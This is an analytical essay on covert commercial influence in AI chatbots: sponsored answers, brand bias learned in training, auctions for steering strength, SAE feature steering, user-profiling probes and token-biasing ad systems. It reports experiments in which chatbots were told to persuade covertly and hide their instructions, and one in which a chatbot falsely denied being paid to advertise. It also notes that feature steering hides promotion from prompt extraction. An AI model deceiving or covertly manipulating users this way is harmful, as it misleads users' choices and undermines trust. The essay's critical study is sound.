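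The paid change of tone is fairly clearly wrong on all three accounts. A chatbot could tell someone that guests love one hotel's rooftop bar and that another hotel is adequate, though some find it noisy, and every word could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of the other among typical manipulative tactics. Qiu and Mei cite a preregistered experiment by Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in which articles written by a language model shifted readers' attitudes to policies by selective emphasis alone, with factual accuracy held constant.

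A company might rightly object that no answer is neutral, because every description has some tone. But the definition only requires the answer that the model would have given without the payment, whether or not that answer is neutral. Finding it is difficult in practice, because a model's wording varies from one run to the next and with small changes in the question. Qiu and Mei list this difficulty as an open problem.

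The dispute over the general notice is about what the user has to know. Suppose sponsors change one answer in twenty. A user who has read the notice can either distrust all twenty answers and lose the benefit of nineteen honest ones, or trust all twenty and be misled by one. From the notice, the user learns about the company's business arrangement but not whether a sponsor changed the answer in front of them. Qiu and Mei want users or auditors to be able to establish that an intervention happened and which part of the process it affected, estimate its effect, and discount or refuse it. The notice barely helps with any of these, except that a user can refuse the intervention by leaving the service.

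An answer that a sponsor has changed is still covertly influenced even if users agreed to the arrangement, because they know at most that sponsors sometimes change answers, not that a sponsor changed this one. Users who have read and understood the notice no longer believe that every answer is independent, so the company deceives them less than it would by saying nothing. The notice mostly affects how much blame the company deserves.

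### Brands that models favour when nobody pays

Models prefer some brands to others even when no one has paid for it, and three studies from 2026 measured how strongly. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually answered Nike. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The leading brand differed between naming and picking in 26 of the 42 categories, changing from Chrome to Firefox and from Delta to Singapore Airlines, for example. On average, a model gave its usual brand in 89% of its answers to the naming question but picked that brand only 31% of the time. Models from rival companies mostly switched to the same new brand.

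Parikh then looked for the source of the preference in three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. The largest shift came with preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models. Yet in 260,000 pairs used for one family of models, the better answer named the picked brand in a relevant request only three times. Choices that didn't involve brands shifted too. When one of the models was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% before any of this later training to 67% after preference optimisation.

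Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the other AI models that judged which answers were better. In one of the three models, where GPT-4o had rated the answers, preference optimisation moved the choices about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This evidence is suggestive at best, because all three models come from one laboratory and, in one of them, the sampled answers changed at a later stage than the probabilities did. But if the finding holds, a developer can give its model a steady preference for one shoe company without showing it a comparison of shoes.

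In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients. One brand was real and nine were invented. A model with no preference would choose the real brand about 10% of the time, but the models chose it in all 670 valid trials. But the advantage was very weak, since an invented brand won half of head-to-head comparisons once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. When the real brand had clearly worse specifications, the models chose it in fewer than 5% of trials.

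This appears to conflict with Parikh's finding that models pass over the market leader, but the two studies tested different choices. Chu and Hou compared a known name with unknown ones, while Parikh's models chose among real brands. Fame seems to decide a model's choice when the model has no other information, and to matter much less among well-known brands.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, support this reading. They asked six models for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, 40 times per model and category, which produced 1,200 lists. Craftsman drills, L.L.Bean jackets and Braun coffee makers never appeared. A brand's prominence in the lists correlated most strongly with how often people searched for it on Google, while its advertising spending predicted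 almost nothing after controlling for the other measures. These correlations don't show that searches cause recommendations. The models did have information about the omitted brands. L.L.Bean, for example, appeared in 88.5% of lists when the questions borrowed its marketing language.

None of this is covert commercial influence, since nobody changed the answers for a seller. In Qiu and Mei's formula, the preference appears in both terms and cancels out. It also isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, which requires an attempt, or on Susser and colleagues' account, which requires somebody to exploit the user. Klenk's account is broader. His blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* discusses influence that is not accidental even though nobody intends it, and also discusses recommender systems and generative AI. On this view, a company might manipulate users by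 training a model to give whatever answers the judges like, if it never checks whether those answers give good reasons.

A bias can also become covert influence once the company knows about it. Suppose a company discovers that its model favours a shop that pays it commission, and leaves the bias in place because of the commission. Under a strict reading of the definition, this isn't covert influence because the company hasn't changed the answer, but that seems wrong. The better baseline is what the company would have done without the commission. If it would have corrected the bias, keeping it is covert influence too.

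Parikh found one preference that could raise suspicion of covert commercial influence. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But skewed answers like these are poor evidence of a deal. A model trained to describe itself as Claude might well recommend Claude without anyone intending it, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

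### Users, auditors and the company's own staff

Covert commercial influence is, by definition, hidden from users. A company that discloses its sponsorship contracts to a regulator but not to the public still influences its users covertly, although it is much easier to hold to account. Users are also in the worst position to discover the influence themselves, because they see one answer and have nothing to compare it with.

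An outside auditor could easily measure the hotel chain's 30% by asking the same question thousands of times, but would still lack the 12% to compare it with. Brooks is the leading pick among running shoes with no known payment, and an auditor who saw only the answers would have trouble telling it from a sponsor. If the auditor had measured the chatbot before the payments began, a sudden jump would be informative, but a new version of the model could also cause one. Qiu and Mei note that when a company biases which documents its software retrieves, an auditor would need the document index or the ranking scores, which outsiders usually can't get.

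Commercial influence can be hidden from the chatbot company too. Someone there has to know about a paid arrangement, although the people who sign the contract needn't tell the people who test the model. But Qiu and Mei also include influence by outsiders who plant text for the model to read without the company's cooperation. Chu and Hou tested a version of this by adding authoritative-sounding claims, such as invented clinical evidence, to the description of a fictional skincare brand, while keeping all its specifications equal to those of a real brand. The models chose the fictional brand 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without the claims. A seller who did this in a real product listing would be covertly influencing users and also deceiving the chatbot company.

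This affects what the complaint in step 3 can be. Qiu and Mei recommend disclosure for paid influence, competition law where a company favours its own products, and better security against outsiders. Telling the company to be honest with its users can't help when the company doesn't know about the influence either.

### Whether people notice, and whether it changes what they choose

Experiments on hidden promotion in chatbots have mostly used written instructions to the model. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and gave it hidden instructions to work relevant products into its answers. They didn't steer features. Their 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. About a third used a version without ads, about a third used a version with unlabelled ads, and the rest used a version that put a small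 "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer containing an ad. Everyone did a few everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then filled in a questionnaire.

In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognize them as advertising. Some assumed the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn or Coursera because they were popular. People rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than its answers without ads, partly because some mistook the product links for references. When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, its reply was no.

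Qiu and Mei overstate the study's best-known figure when they write that 49% of users cannot detect ads woven into answers. Tang and colleagues' figure of 49.15% seems to be the share of people in the labelled groups, 29 out of about 59, who neither noticed nor clicked the small blue "Sponsored" link. It isn't direct evidence about people who saw unlabelled ads. The groups were also small, with around 30 people for each combination of model and ad type. The study measured what people thought of the answers but didn't test whether they went on to buy anything different.

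*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did test what people chose. Each of 2,012 regular e-book readers picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. Software secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Here too, the promotion came from instructions and the order of the books, with no change to the models' features.

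Each of the five conditions had about 400 people. The last column gives the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
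| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot by itself made little difference to the share of people who took a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. Only 22.3% of these people reported any bias when asked afterwards, and that fell to 14.6% when the chatbot also concealed its aim.

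The models did this largely without lying. Salvi and colleagues found outright false claims only about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of unsponsored ones. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. Praise for the sponsored books was almost universal but didn't predict who would choose them. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so some of the association may reflect which readers were easier to persuade. Even so, this case is close to the paid change of tone with no false statement, and it suggests that such a change can alter what people choose.

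The effect of the labels is harder to interpret. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so it could easily have missed a real effect of five or six. The labelled group also took part in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that a warning and a label don't bring the rate back to anywhere near 27%. This counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. The chatbot used almost exactly the same tactics with the labels as without them, to nearly the same effect, and it would be odd if a word next to the book's title had turned manipulation into honest persuasion.

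Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that doing so reduced persuasion. Before the chat, 497 people saw a disclosure of the intent, 494 saw only a label saying they would be talking to an AI, and 509 saw neither. Of those who saw the disclosure of intent, 79.1% remembered it. People may find it easier to use a statement of what the chatbot is trying to do than a tag on a product. But Salvi's participants had also heard in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, so the two results are not easy to reconcile. People's reports of what they noticed may also be unreliable, since in the same study 29.5% of those who had seen no label said they had seen one.

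An instruction to persuade gained 34.4 percentage points over neutral descriptions, while an instruction to persuade covertly gained 13.8. Concealment removed 60% of the gain, but the share of people who noticed any bias fell by only about a third. In the earlier comparison between the profit from cheating and the expected cost of exposure, hiding the promotion therefore lowered the profit by more than it lowered suspicion. However, people can suspect bias without exposing it, and a motivated company could refine its instructions far beyond what Salvi and colleagues tried.

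The real effects could be larger than these, because a real advertiser would match products to people, whereas the sponsored books here were chosen at random. They could also be smaller, because the participants weren't spending their own money and a reader who wants a good thriller may not much mind which one. When offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, with no clear difference between the conditions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page, so most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The experiments didn't test choices like a mortgage or a medicine, where people would have more to lose from the same treatment.

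## What features could add to advertising

The hidden promotion in those experiments came from written instructions. Step 1 of the argument for restraint is about a different method. It claims that research on features gives whoever runs a model fine control over its answers. Golden Gate Claude showed that one feature can dominate a chatbot's conversation, but a seller needs a subtler effect that favours one product and leaves the answer worth reading.

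The clearest published proposal for selling this kind of control is in an appendix to *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes an auction in which several advertisers compete to influence a single chatbot answer. All seven researchers work at universities, and Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety, provided part of their funding.

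### An auction for influence over one answer

Their main example is a chatbot at an information kiosk in a mall food court. Restaurants pay to influence its recommendations, and the platform gives each of them a strength level, a whole number starting at 0. A restaurant at level 0 gets no promotion, while one at the top level gets openly promotional language. If someone asks for spicy food and a restaurant called Thai Spice Garden has a low level, the chatbot names it alongside a Sichuan rival. At a high level, the chatbot calls it the best choice "hands down" and warns that anyone who skips its curry will regret it.

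The platform looks for the combination of levels that gives its answers the highest total value to the advertisers and the user. Very heavy promotion can lower the total because it annoys the user. The search is too slow to run while somebody waits for an answer, so the platform would run it every hour or every day and use the same combination for everybody until the next search.

A restaurant might lie about how much it values a mention. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues use a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, a classic design in which each advertiser pays the cost it imposes on everyone else:

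pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ(s*)

Here s* is the chosen combination of levels, Vⱼ(s*) is its value to party j (including the user), and W₋ᵢ is the highest total value the others could get if advertiser i had level 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a fast-food restaurant called QuickBite, the best combination would be worth 78 to Thai Spice Garden and 64 to users, for a total of 142. With QuickBite in the auction, they get 72 and 63, for a total of 135, so QuickBite pays the difference of 7. If the result is worth 52 to QuickBite, its net gain is 45, which equals the total value to everyone, 187, minus 142. QuickBite's report can't change the 142, so it gains most when the platform finds the combination with the highest true total, and reporting honestly helps the platform do that. In practice the guarantee is only approximate because the platform has to estimate all of these values.

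In theory, this design protects users quite well, because if promoting QuickBite made users 10 units worse off, QuickBite would have to pay 10 more. But the protection depends entirely on how the platform chooses to calculate users' welfare.

### What the food-court scores measured

The experiments used fictional restaurants and diners. One language model, DeepSeek-chat, wrote answers for five users, such as a student on a tight budget and a parent with two children. Another, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from the point of view of the user and of each restaurant. The experiments did not involve features. The strength levels were instructions in the system prompt that specified how much effort the chatbot should make to show a preference for each restaurant, from none to maximal. The prompt also instructed the chatbot not to reveal these instructions.

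The table gives the best combination of levels for five goals, with scores averaged over the five users. Liu and colleagues don't give user scores for the last two goals, which don't take the user into account.

| What the platform maximises | Level for QuickBite | Level for Thai Spice Garden | QuickBite's score | Thai Spice Garden's score | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value, with users counted at one fifth | 4 | 4 | 52.41 | 73.56 | 60.02 |
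| Total value, with everyone counted equally | 2 | 2 | 51.59 | 72.46 | 63.77 |
| Total value, with users counted five times | 2 | 4 | 44.18 | 77.17 | 65.62 |
| QuickBite's score only | 3 | 0 | 52.44 | 57.07 | – |
| Thai Spice Garden's score only | 0 | 4 | 45.18 | 77.72 | – |

Thai Spice Garden's score is about 20 points higher in the row where the platform serves only that restaurant than in the row where it serves only QuickBite. QuickBite's score varies much less and peaks at level 3, so the most forceful promotion wasn't the best even for QuickBite, which was paying for it. The user's score barely changes, differing by less than 6 points between a platform that mostly ignores users and one that puts them first.

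The reason may be that the judge scored answers on how informative, entertaining and readable they were for the user, without a separate test of whether they were true. In one answer, written with QuickBite at level 3 and its rival at 0, the chatbot told someone who wanted a healthy lunch about QuickBite's quinoa bowls, salads and whole-grain wraps. The system prompt had described a menu of burgers, fries, chicken nuggets and combo meals. The judge gave this answer 51.66 for the user, which is lower than usual but still high for an answer that recommended food not on the menu.

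The restaurants' scores are odd too. QuickBite got 66.77 for that answer, which was devoted to its own food. With the levels at 0 and 4, the chatbot sent the same person to Thai Spice Garden for papaya salad and compared it favourably with "typical fast-food fare", but QuickBite still got 60.07. It's hard to believe that a restaurant would value the second answer almost as highly as the first. In another case, the judge was given only the opening of an answer telling a hurried office worker to go to QuickBite, and it gave Thai Spice Garden 105.64 on a scale that should stop at 100. Having to predict the rest of the answer doesn't explain a score above the maximum.

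The scores are weak evidence of commercial value. The answers are better evidence of influence, because the same user asking the same question got opposite recommendations depending on the levels. The user's needs also mattered. With QuickBite at 2 and Thai Spice Garden at 3, the chatbot still first recommended QuickBite to the student and the parent, and praised Thai Spice Garden only later in the answer.

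In this kind of search, the platform wants promotion that is strong enough to help advertisers but not so strong that users mind. Users probably mind promotion less when they don't notice it, and if so, the search would drift towards hidden promotion even if nobody at the platform intended it. The judge's instructions for scoring the user's side didn't mention that anyone had paid for influence, so the experiments can't show whether users would object to the payment itself.

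### Paying for "luxury" or for a brand's own feature

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest several replacements for written instructions, including small advertiser-specific additions to the model's weights. The one that matters for step 1 uses SAE features. An advertiser would submit a list of levels for features such as "luxury" or "affordability" instead of a single strength level, and the platform would search for the best combination of everybody's lists. Alternatively, the platform could train an SAE with features that stand for the advertisers (their examples are "Alpha Hotels" and "Beta Airlines"), and each company would pay to turn up its own feature.

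The paper predicts that features will allow more nuanced and targeted content. It also mentions that features aren't vulnerable to prompt stealing, in which someone tricks a chatbot into reciting its hidden instructions. It presents this as a technical advantage and doesn't propose deceiving anyone. But this is probably the remark in the appendix most relevant to the argument for restraint, because if a feature steered a chatbot toward a sponsor, a user who got the chatbot to print its whole system prompt would find nothing about the sponsor.

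Both versions have problems that the appendix doesn't work through. Turning up a "luxury" feature would tend to make every hotel in the answer sound luxurious, including rivals of the one that paid. The platform would need a rule that turns the feature up only while the model is describing the paying hotel. In 2024, Anthropic listed this kind of conditional steering as future work.

A brand's own feature avoids that problem, but an airline's feature, for example, would presumably be active in text about its crashes and strikes as well as its fares. Turning it up should therefore make the model mention the airline more often, but not necessarily more favorably. An SAE also learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations, so the platform can't simply specify one for Beta Airlines. It would probably be easier to get a direction for the company by subtracting average activations.

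More advertisers would also make the search much larger. With five levels each, two restaurants have 25 possible combinations and ten advertisers have almost 10 million, even if each asks for only one feature. The paper's search methods don't need to try every combination, but Liu and colleagues tested them on text with only two advertisers and left larger markets to future work.

### The ice cream and lemon trial

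Liu and colleagues tried steering with features on a small scale. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and an SAE that other researchers had trained for it. They chose one feature for ice cream and one for lemon, then asked the model for help planning the perfect movie night with eight guests, including what to buy.

They used four strengths for ice cream (0, 31.8, 63.7 and 127.3) and five for lemon (0, 23.0, 46.0, 91.9 and 183.9), for 20 combinations. The top strength for each feature matched the highest level seen in practice. Each answer was limited to 256 tokens, and all 20 used the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. As the strengths rose, ice cream and lemons became more prominent in the shopping advice. At very high strengths, the text became worse and less coherent.

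The trial shows that features can push products into shopping advice, but it was an easy case because ice cream belongs on a movie-night shopping list anyway. An ice cream seller would want the steered answer to name its brand and not a competitor's, and neither feature stood for a brand. Nobody bid for the features, so the auction and the steering have never been tested together. The trial didn't include readers, so it provides no evidence on whether people would notice the promotion or act on it.

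Twenty answers to one question provide little evidence about reliability either. With another seed, the model might have suggested ice cream without steering, or become incoherent at a lower steering strength. The experiment also didn't compare steering with a system prompt that simply asked for ice cream.

However, this grid included spoiled answers even though it stopped at the highest recorded level, whereas Golden Gate Claude kept talking with its feature at ten times its highest recorded level. The comparison is imperfect because the two trials used different models and Liu and colleagues steered two features at once. But steering several at once will be normal if competing advertisers each get a feature.

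They propose labelling answers as influenced by sponsors and adding a further explanation listing the advertisers and their strength levels. This improves on a general notice because a user could see, for example, that a hotel chain had paid for level 4. But the user still couldn't see what the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsorship. If the chatbot had been told not to reveal its instructions, as in the food-court experiments, the platform would also have to provide the explanation outside the conversation.

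They acknowledge that prompts are more transparent to a layperson than SAE features. Anyone can understand an instruction to make a great effort to show preference for Thai Spice Garden. To understand a record that feature 8370 was at 46.0, a layperson has to be told that 8370 is the lemon feature and trust that the label is right.

### How precisely a feature can be aimed

Anthropic's study of steering and social bias, from October 2024, is the natural starting point, although its model is long out of date. The team steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one at a time, and measured the effects with multiple-choice tests. Between strengths of −5 and 5, the model's score on a general knowledge test held up fairly well. Beyond that range it fell sharply. (Strengths from different studies aren't comparable, since they depend on the SAE and on how the researchers apply the push.)

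Some features had large effects within the safe range. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers about 50 percentage points more often. This is probably the closest of these results to what a seller wants, because the feature changed which of a fixed set of options the model chose.

But the same feature raised anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration raised them by only 3.9. Another feature, labelled as awareness of gender bias, increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label did not show whether turning the feature up would increase or reduce bias. In a preliminary comparison, written prompts had about the same mix of intended and unintended effects.

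The labels are a bigger problem than they might seem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's work using published SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The basic technique worked, and turning up a coffee feature made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

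Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", actually responded to the letters "coff". It became active on "coffin", and with the feature turned far down, the model wrote about lowering a casket at a funeral. A feature labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". A company whose name is an ordinary word, like Apple or Shell, might well pay for a feature that makes the model write about fruit or beaches instead of the company.

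Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the model's 32 layers with coffee in their labels. Three had exactly the same label and behaved differently. The effect of strength could be erratic as well:

- A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a strength of 5. At 6 and 8 it first named hot tea, and at 8 the grammar began to suffer.
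- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" never produced a pigeon when the model had to name a bird. At every strength they report, it gave the American robin.

An advertiser who paid to promote coffee would want a refund if the output was about tea. Still, Ronge and colleagues hand-picked these examples from short outputs to test whether steering is reliable enough for safety-critical uses. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety.

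Features can meet a much lower standard and still be useful for advertising. A company could try all 150 coffee features on thousands of ordinary questions and keep the one that sells the most coffee, whatever its label. It would lose little if that feature failed in one conversation out of ten. Ronge and colleagues recommend judging features by their effects on output more than by their labels, and a company interested only in sales would do that anyway. A company that wanted to hide the promotion would have to be more careful, because a sudden change of subject or a broken sentence could reveal it.

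Testing every feature takes a lot of computing, so it would help to know in advance which ones will work well. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four small or medium-sized open models, using only information available before steering, such as how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction. Duan measured how consistently steering a feature changed the likely next words from one text to another, and how many other features it disturbed.

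The predictions were partly accurate. In Llama 3.1, the rank correlation between predicted and measured disturbance was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Duan then picked new features that the method predicted would be clean or messy and steered with them on fresh texts. The clean ones disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same size of effect, but weren't significantly more consistent. In GPT-2, the clean group did better on both measures. In Pythia, another small model, it did better only on consistency. Gemma 2 showed just a small improvement in disturbance. The most useful predictor also changed from model to model, so a company would have to redo the work for its own model.

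Consistency scores run from 0 to 1, and in Llama even the features predicted to be clean averaged only 0.22, compared with 0.61 in GPT-2. A seller who turned up a typical feature in Llama would therefore get quite different effects in different conversations. Duan sampled the features without any product in mind and pushed each by a fixed amount at the last token only, so a carefully chosen feature might do better, but labelling a feature is not enough to make it a reliable control.

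Steering a model to sell something may not require a feature that represents the product. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that distinguish talking to somebody from continuing a text. Adding one of these to the chat version of Gemma 2 made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. On posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, its score for validating the writer rose from 0.50 to 0.81. It also gave up correct answers 85% of the time when a user objected, up from 75%.

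A shop might like an assistant that agrees with whatever a customer is already inclined to buy. Sun and colleagues didn't test purchases, and a flattering assistant might just as easily agree with a customer who wanted to save the money. But the result suggests that audits for commercial influence shouldn't look only for features named after brands. The side effect would also be hard to predict from the feature's label, which refers to addressing someone rather than flattering them.

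Step 1 is partly right. Whoever runs a model can use features to bring a topic into its answers, change its tone and sometimes change its choice among fixed options. None of these experiments used features to make a model prefer one brand over a close competitor without changing the rest of its advice, which is the control a covert advertiser would most want. This may be a gap in the research more than a limit of the technique, since the studies were designed to answer other questions.

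### Feature steering as a product

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has already sold businesses a tool for adjusting features in open models, though not for hidden ads. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a company blog post from November 2024, set out the commercial case. For instance, a developer could make a model more concise by degrees, whereas a prompt tends to make it either concise or not. A business could adjust features for each of ten customer types instead of maintaining ten prompts, or give its customer service agent a distinctive brand voice.

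This was a sales pitch, and its only measurement was a chart showing answers getting shorter as the conciseness setting changed. The contrast with prompts also seems overstated, because a user can ask for two sentences or ten in a prompt. Goodfire described steering as an addition to prompting, useful where prompts aren't enough.

The company also pointed out that steering can't introduce new knowledge, which matters a great deal for advertising because much of it is for new products and temporary offers. A model trained before a phone came out has no feature for that phone, and turning up "luxury" won't supply the price. Those facts would have to reach the model some other way, such as through a system prompt or a retrieved document. Once a company has put the product in the prompt, it may have little reason to use the feature as well.

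In February 2026 Goodfire announced, without giving a reason, that it had deprecated the SAE demo and the programming interface. The company announced a new funding round in the same month, so it presumably wasn't short of money. The deprecation is only weak evidence that businesses weren't eager to steer features, because Goodfire might equally have changed its mind about what to build.

Goodfire's most suggestive example was a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. This needs both reading and writing, because the software first reads a sign of anger in the activations and then changes the model's behaviour in response. A calm customer pays more without knowing that anger would have lowered the price. The same mechanism could also detect eagerness and withhold the discount.

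### What a model infers about its user

Advertisers would pay more for other readings than for anger. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that an open chat model's activations carry information about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They extracted it by training probes, small classifiers that make a guess from an activation. A simple probe computes a score much as a feature reading does, but its weights come from training on conversations where the right answer is known. A high score might mean that the user is probably well off. The user doesn't have to state their income, since hints such as vocabulary or a question about school fees may be enough.

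A company could use such a score to decide which hotels to suggest or which sponsor to favour. Liu and colleagues' auction applies one combination of levels to everybody for an hour or a day, because searching separately for each user would take too long. But a platform could prepare one combination for richer users and another for poorer ones, then use a probe to choose between them during the conversation.

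It is doubtful that this would add much to ordinary targeting. The company already has the whole conversation and can ask a second language model to guess the user's income from it. OpenAI's ad system already uses a model to read the conversation and work out what the user might want. A probe would have no more information to draw on than the second model, though it would need less computation, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway, and its guess would never appear as text.

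Probes also make mistakes, and a wrong estimate could cause harm that is hard to notice. A person who writes in simple sentences because English is their third language might get the suggestions meant for people with little education. Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information to choose its answer.

Some forms of influence may not require a profile of the user. In their work on flattery, Sun and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the other speaker was always labelled "John". The model was about as sycophantic towards names that hadn't appeared in this training as towards John. They conclude that the sycophancy depends on having somebody to talk to, whoever it is. If this holds for commercial chatbots, a company could make its assistant more agreeable to everyone without estimating anyone's age or income.

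Chen and colleagues built their probes to show the readings to the user. Their dashboard sits beside the chat and displays the model's estimates of the user as the conversation goes on. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates and said it gave them a greater sense of control. It also helped them notice biased behaviour in the chatbot.

The user can change the estimates too, which alters how the chatbot behaves. If a shopping assistant had a dashboard like this, a user who suspected the assistant of steering them towards expensive hotels could lower the estimate of their wealth, ask again and compare the answers. But the company would have to provide the dashboard, and a company that used the estimates to sell more expensive rooms would have little reason to do so.

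## Whether hidden promotion needs interpretability

Even if nobody had worked out how to steer features, a company could still make its chatbot favour a hotel chain. It could put an instruction in the system prompt, have a model add mentions of the chain to finished answers, train the chatbot on examples that praise the chain, or directly raise the probability of the chain's name. Step 4 of the argument for restraint claims that there would be less covert influence if researchers held back. That is true only if these other methods are weaker than steering features, cost more, or are easier to detect.

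### Instructions, rewriting and further training

An instruction in the system prompt is the simplest method. *GEM-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with rewriting on ten general questions, 100 real chatbot queries about travel, recipes and software, and 120 product searches. Its prompt method comes from Tang and colleagues' chatbot, in which a language model picks a topic and then a product that fits the conversation, and the software adds the product's description and link to the system prompt. Much of the extra processing goes into picking the product. For a product search, the model had to read about 2,900 extra tokens, because each topic had an average of 370 products. A company with one sponsor in mind could skip this step, and the model would have to read little more than a few extra sentences.

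A prompt gives the company loose control. Only 66% of answers to the general questions contained an advertisement, although Hu and colleagues had chosen questions that suited advertising. The method also made some answers worse. When someone asked how to get from Zürich's main station to a shopping mall, the chatbot suggested Megabus, a long-distance coach company that doesn't operate there. A user might notice such a mistake or get the chatbot to recite its instructions. Any employee with access to the prompt can also read them.

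Rewriting starts with an ordinary answer. The model writes one without advertising, and the software then looks for a relevant ad and the place where it will disturb the text least. It compares the meanings of neighbouring sentences and computes

disturbance = sim(before, after) − ½ × [sim(before, ad) + sim(ad, after)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two neighbouring sentences have a similarity of 0.6, and that the ad's similarity to them is 0.5 and 0.3, an average of 0.4. Inserting the ad between them causes a disturbance of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At another point, the neighbouring sentences have a similarity of 0.4, and the ad's similarity to them is 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.35. The disturbance there is 0.05, so the software chooses that point. The model then rewrites the whole answer to make the ad fit more smoothly into the text.

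Drafting an answer and then rewriting it to include an advertisement takes about twice as many output tokens as the prompt method, and the user has to wait for the draft to finish. But an AI judge rated the rewritten answers higher for accuracy and trust, and 118 human participants preferred them on five of six measures. The instruction to advertise can also be placed in the rewriting step, where a user who extracts the chatbot's own system prompt won't find it. This method is riskier for a company hiding its promotion, though, because it also produces an answer without the advertisement. Outside auditors lack this baseline, but an investigator with inside access could compare the drafts with the final answers if the company keeps them.

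Further training puts the promotion into the weights. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, describe LLM-Auction, a system that trains a model to balance advertising revenue against users' experience. They object that the training is expensive and ties the model to a fixed list of ads, so the company has to retrain it whenever the list changes. A small add-on to the weights for each advertiser, which Liu and colleagues also suggested, would reduce this burden. Users would have no instruction to find. The stored model would be different, but developers change their models often, and comparing the two sets of weights wouldn't show that a sponsor had paid for the difference.

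### How AdSteer pushes a brand name

Lin and colleagues built AdSteer, which uses token steering. The software stores each ad in advance under short phrases describing what a user might want. For example, the ad for ProWritingAid, a grammar checker, is stored under phrases such as "improve analytical writing". When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ads whose phrases are closest in meaning.

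The names of the matching products go into an index that records which token follows which. The name of FiveThirtyEight, an American website about polls and statistics, might consist of the tokens "Five", "Thirty" and "Eight" (a real model may split it differently). While the model writes, the software is always in one of four states:

- **Normal.** The model writes freely. The software only checks whether the latest token could begin a name in the index, as "Five" could.
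- **Triggered.** "Five" might also be the start of "Five examples", so the software waits for one more token without interfering. If the model writes "Thirty", the software becomes active. Otherwise it goes back to normal.
- **Active.** The software adds a bias to the score of any token that would continue the name, which here means "Eight".
- **Detaching.** The push ends because the name is complete, the model has written something else, or the push has faded.

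A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a bias b to one token's score changes its probability from p to

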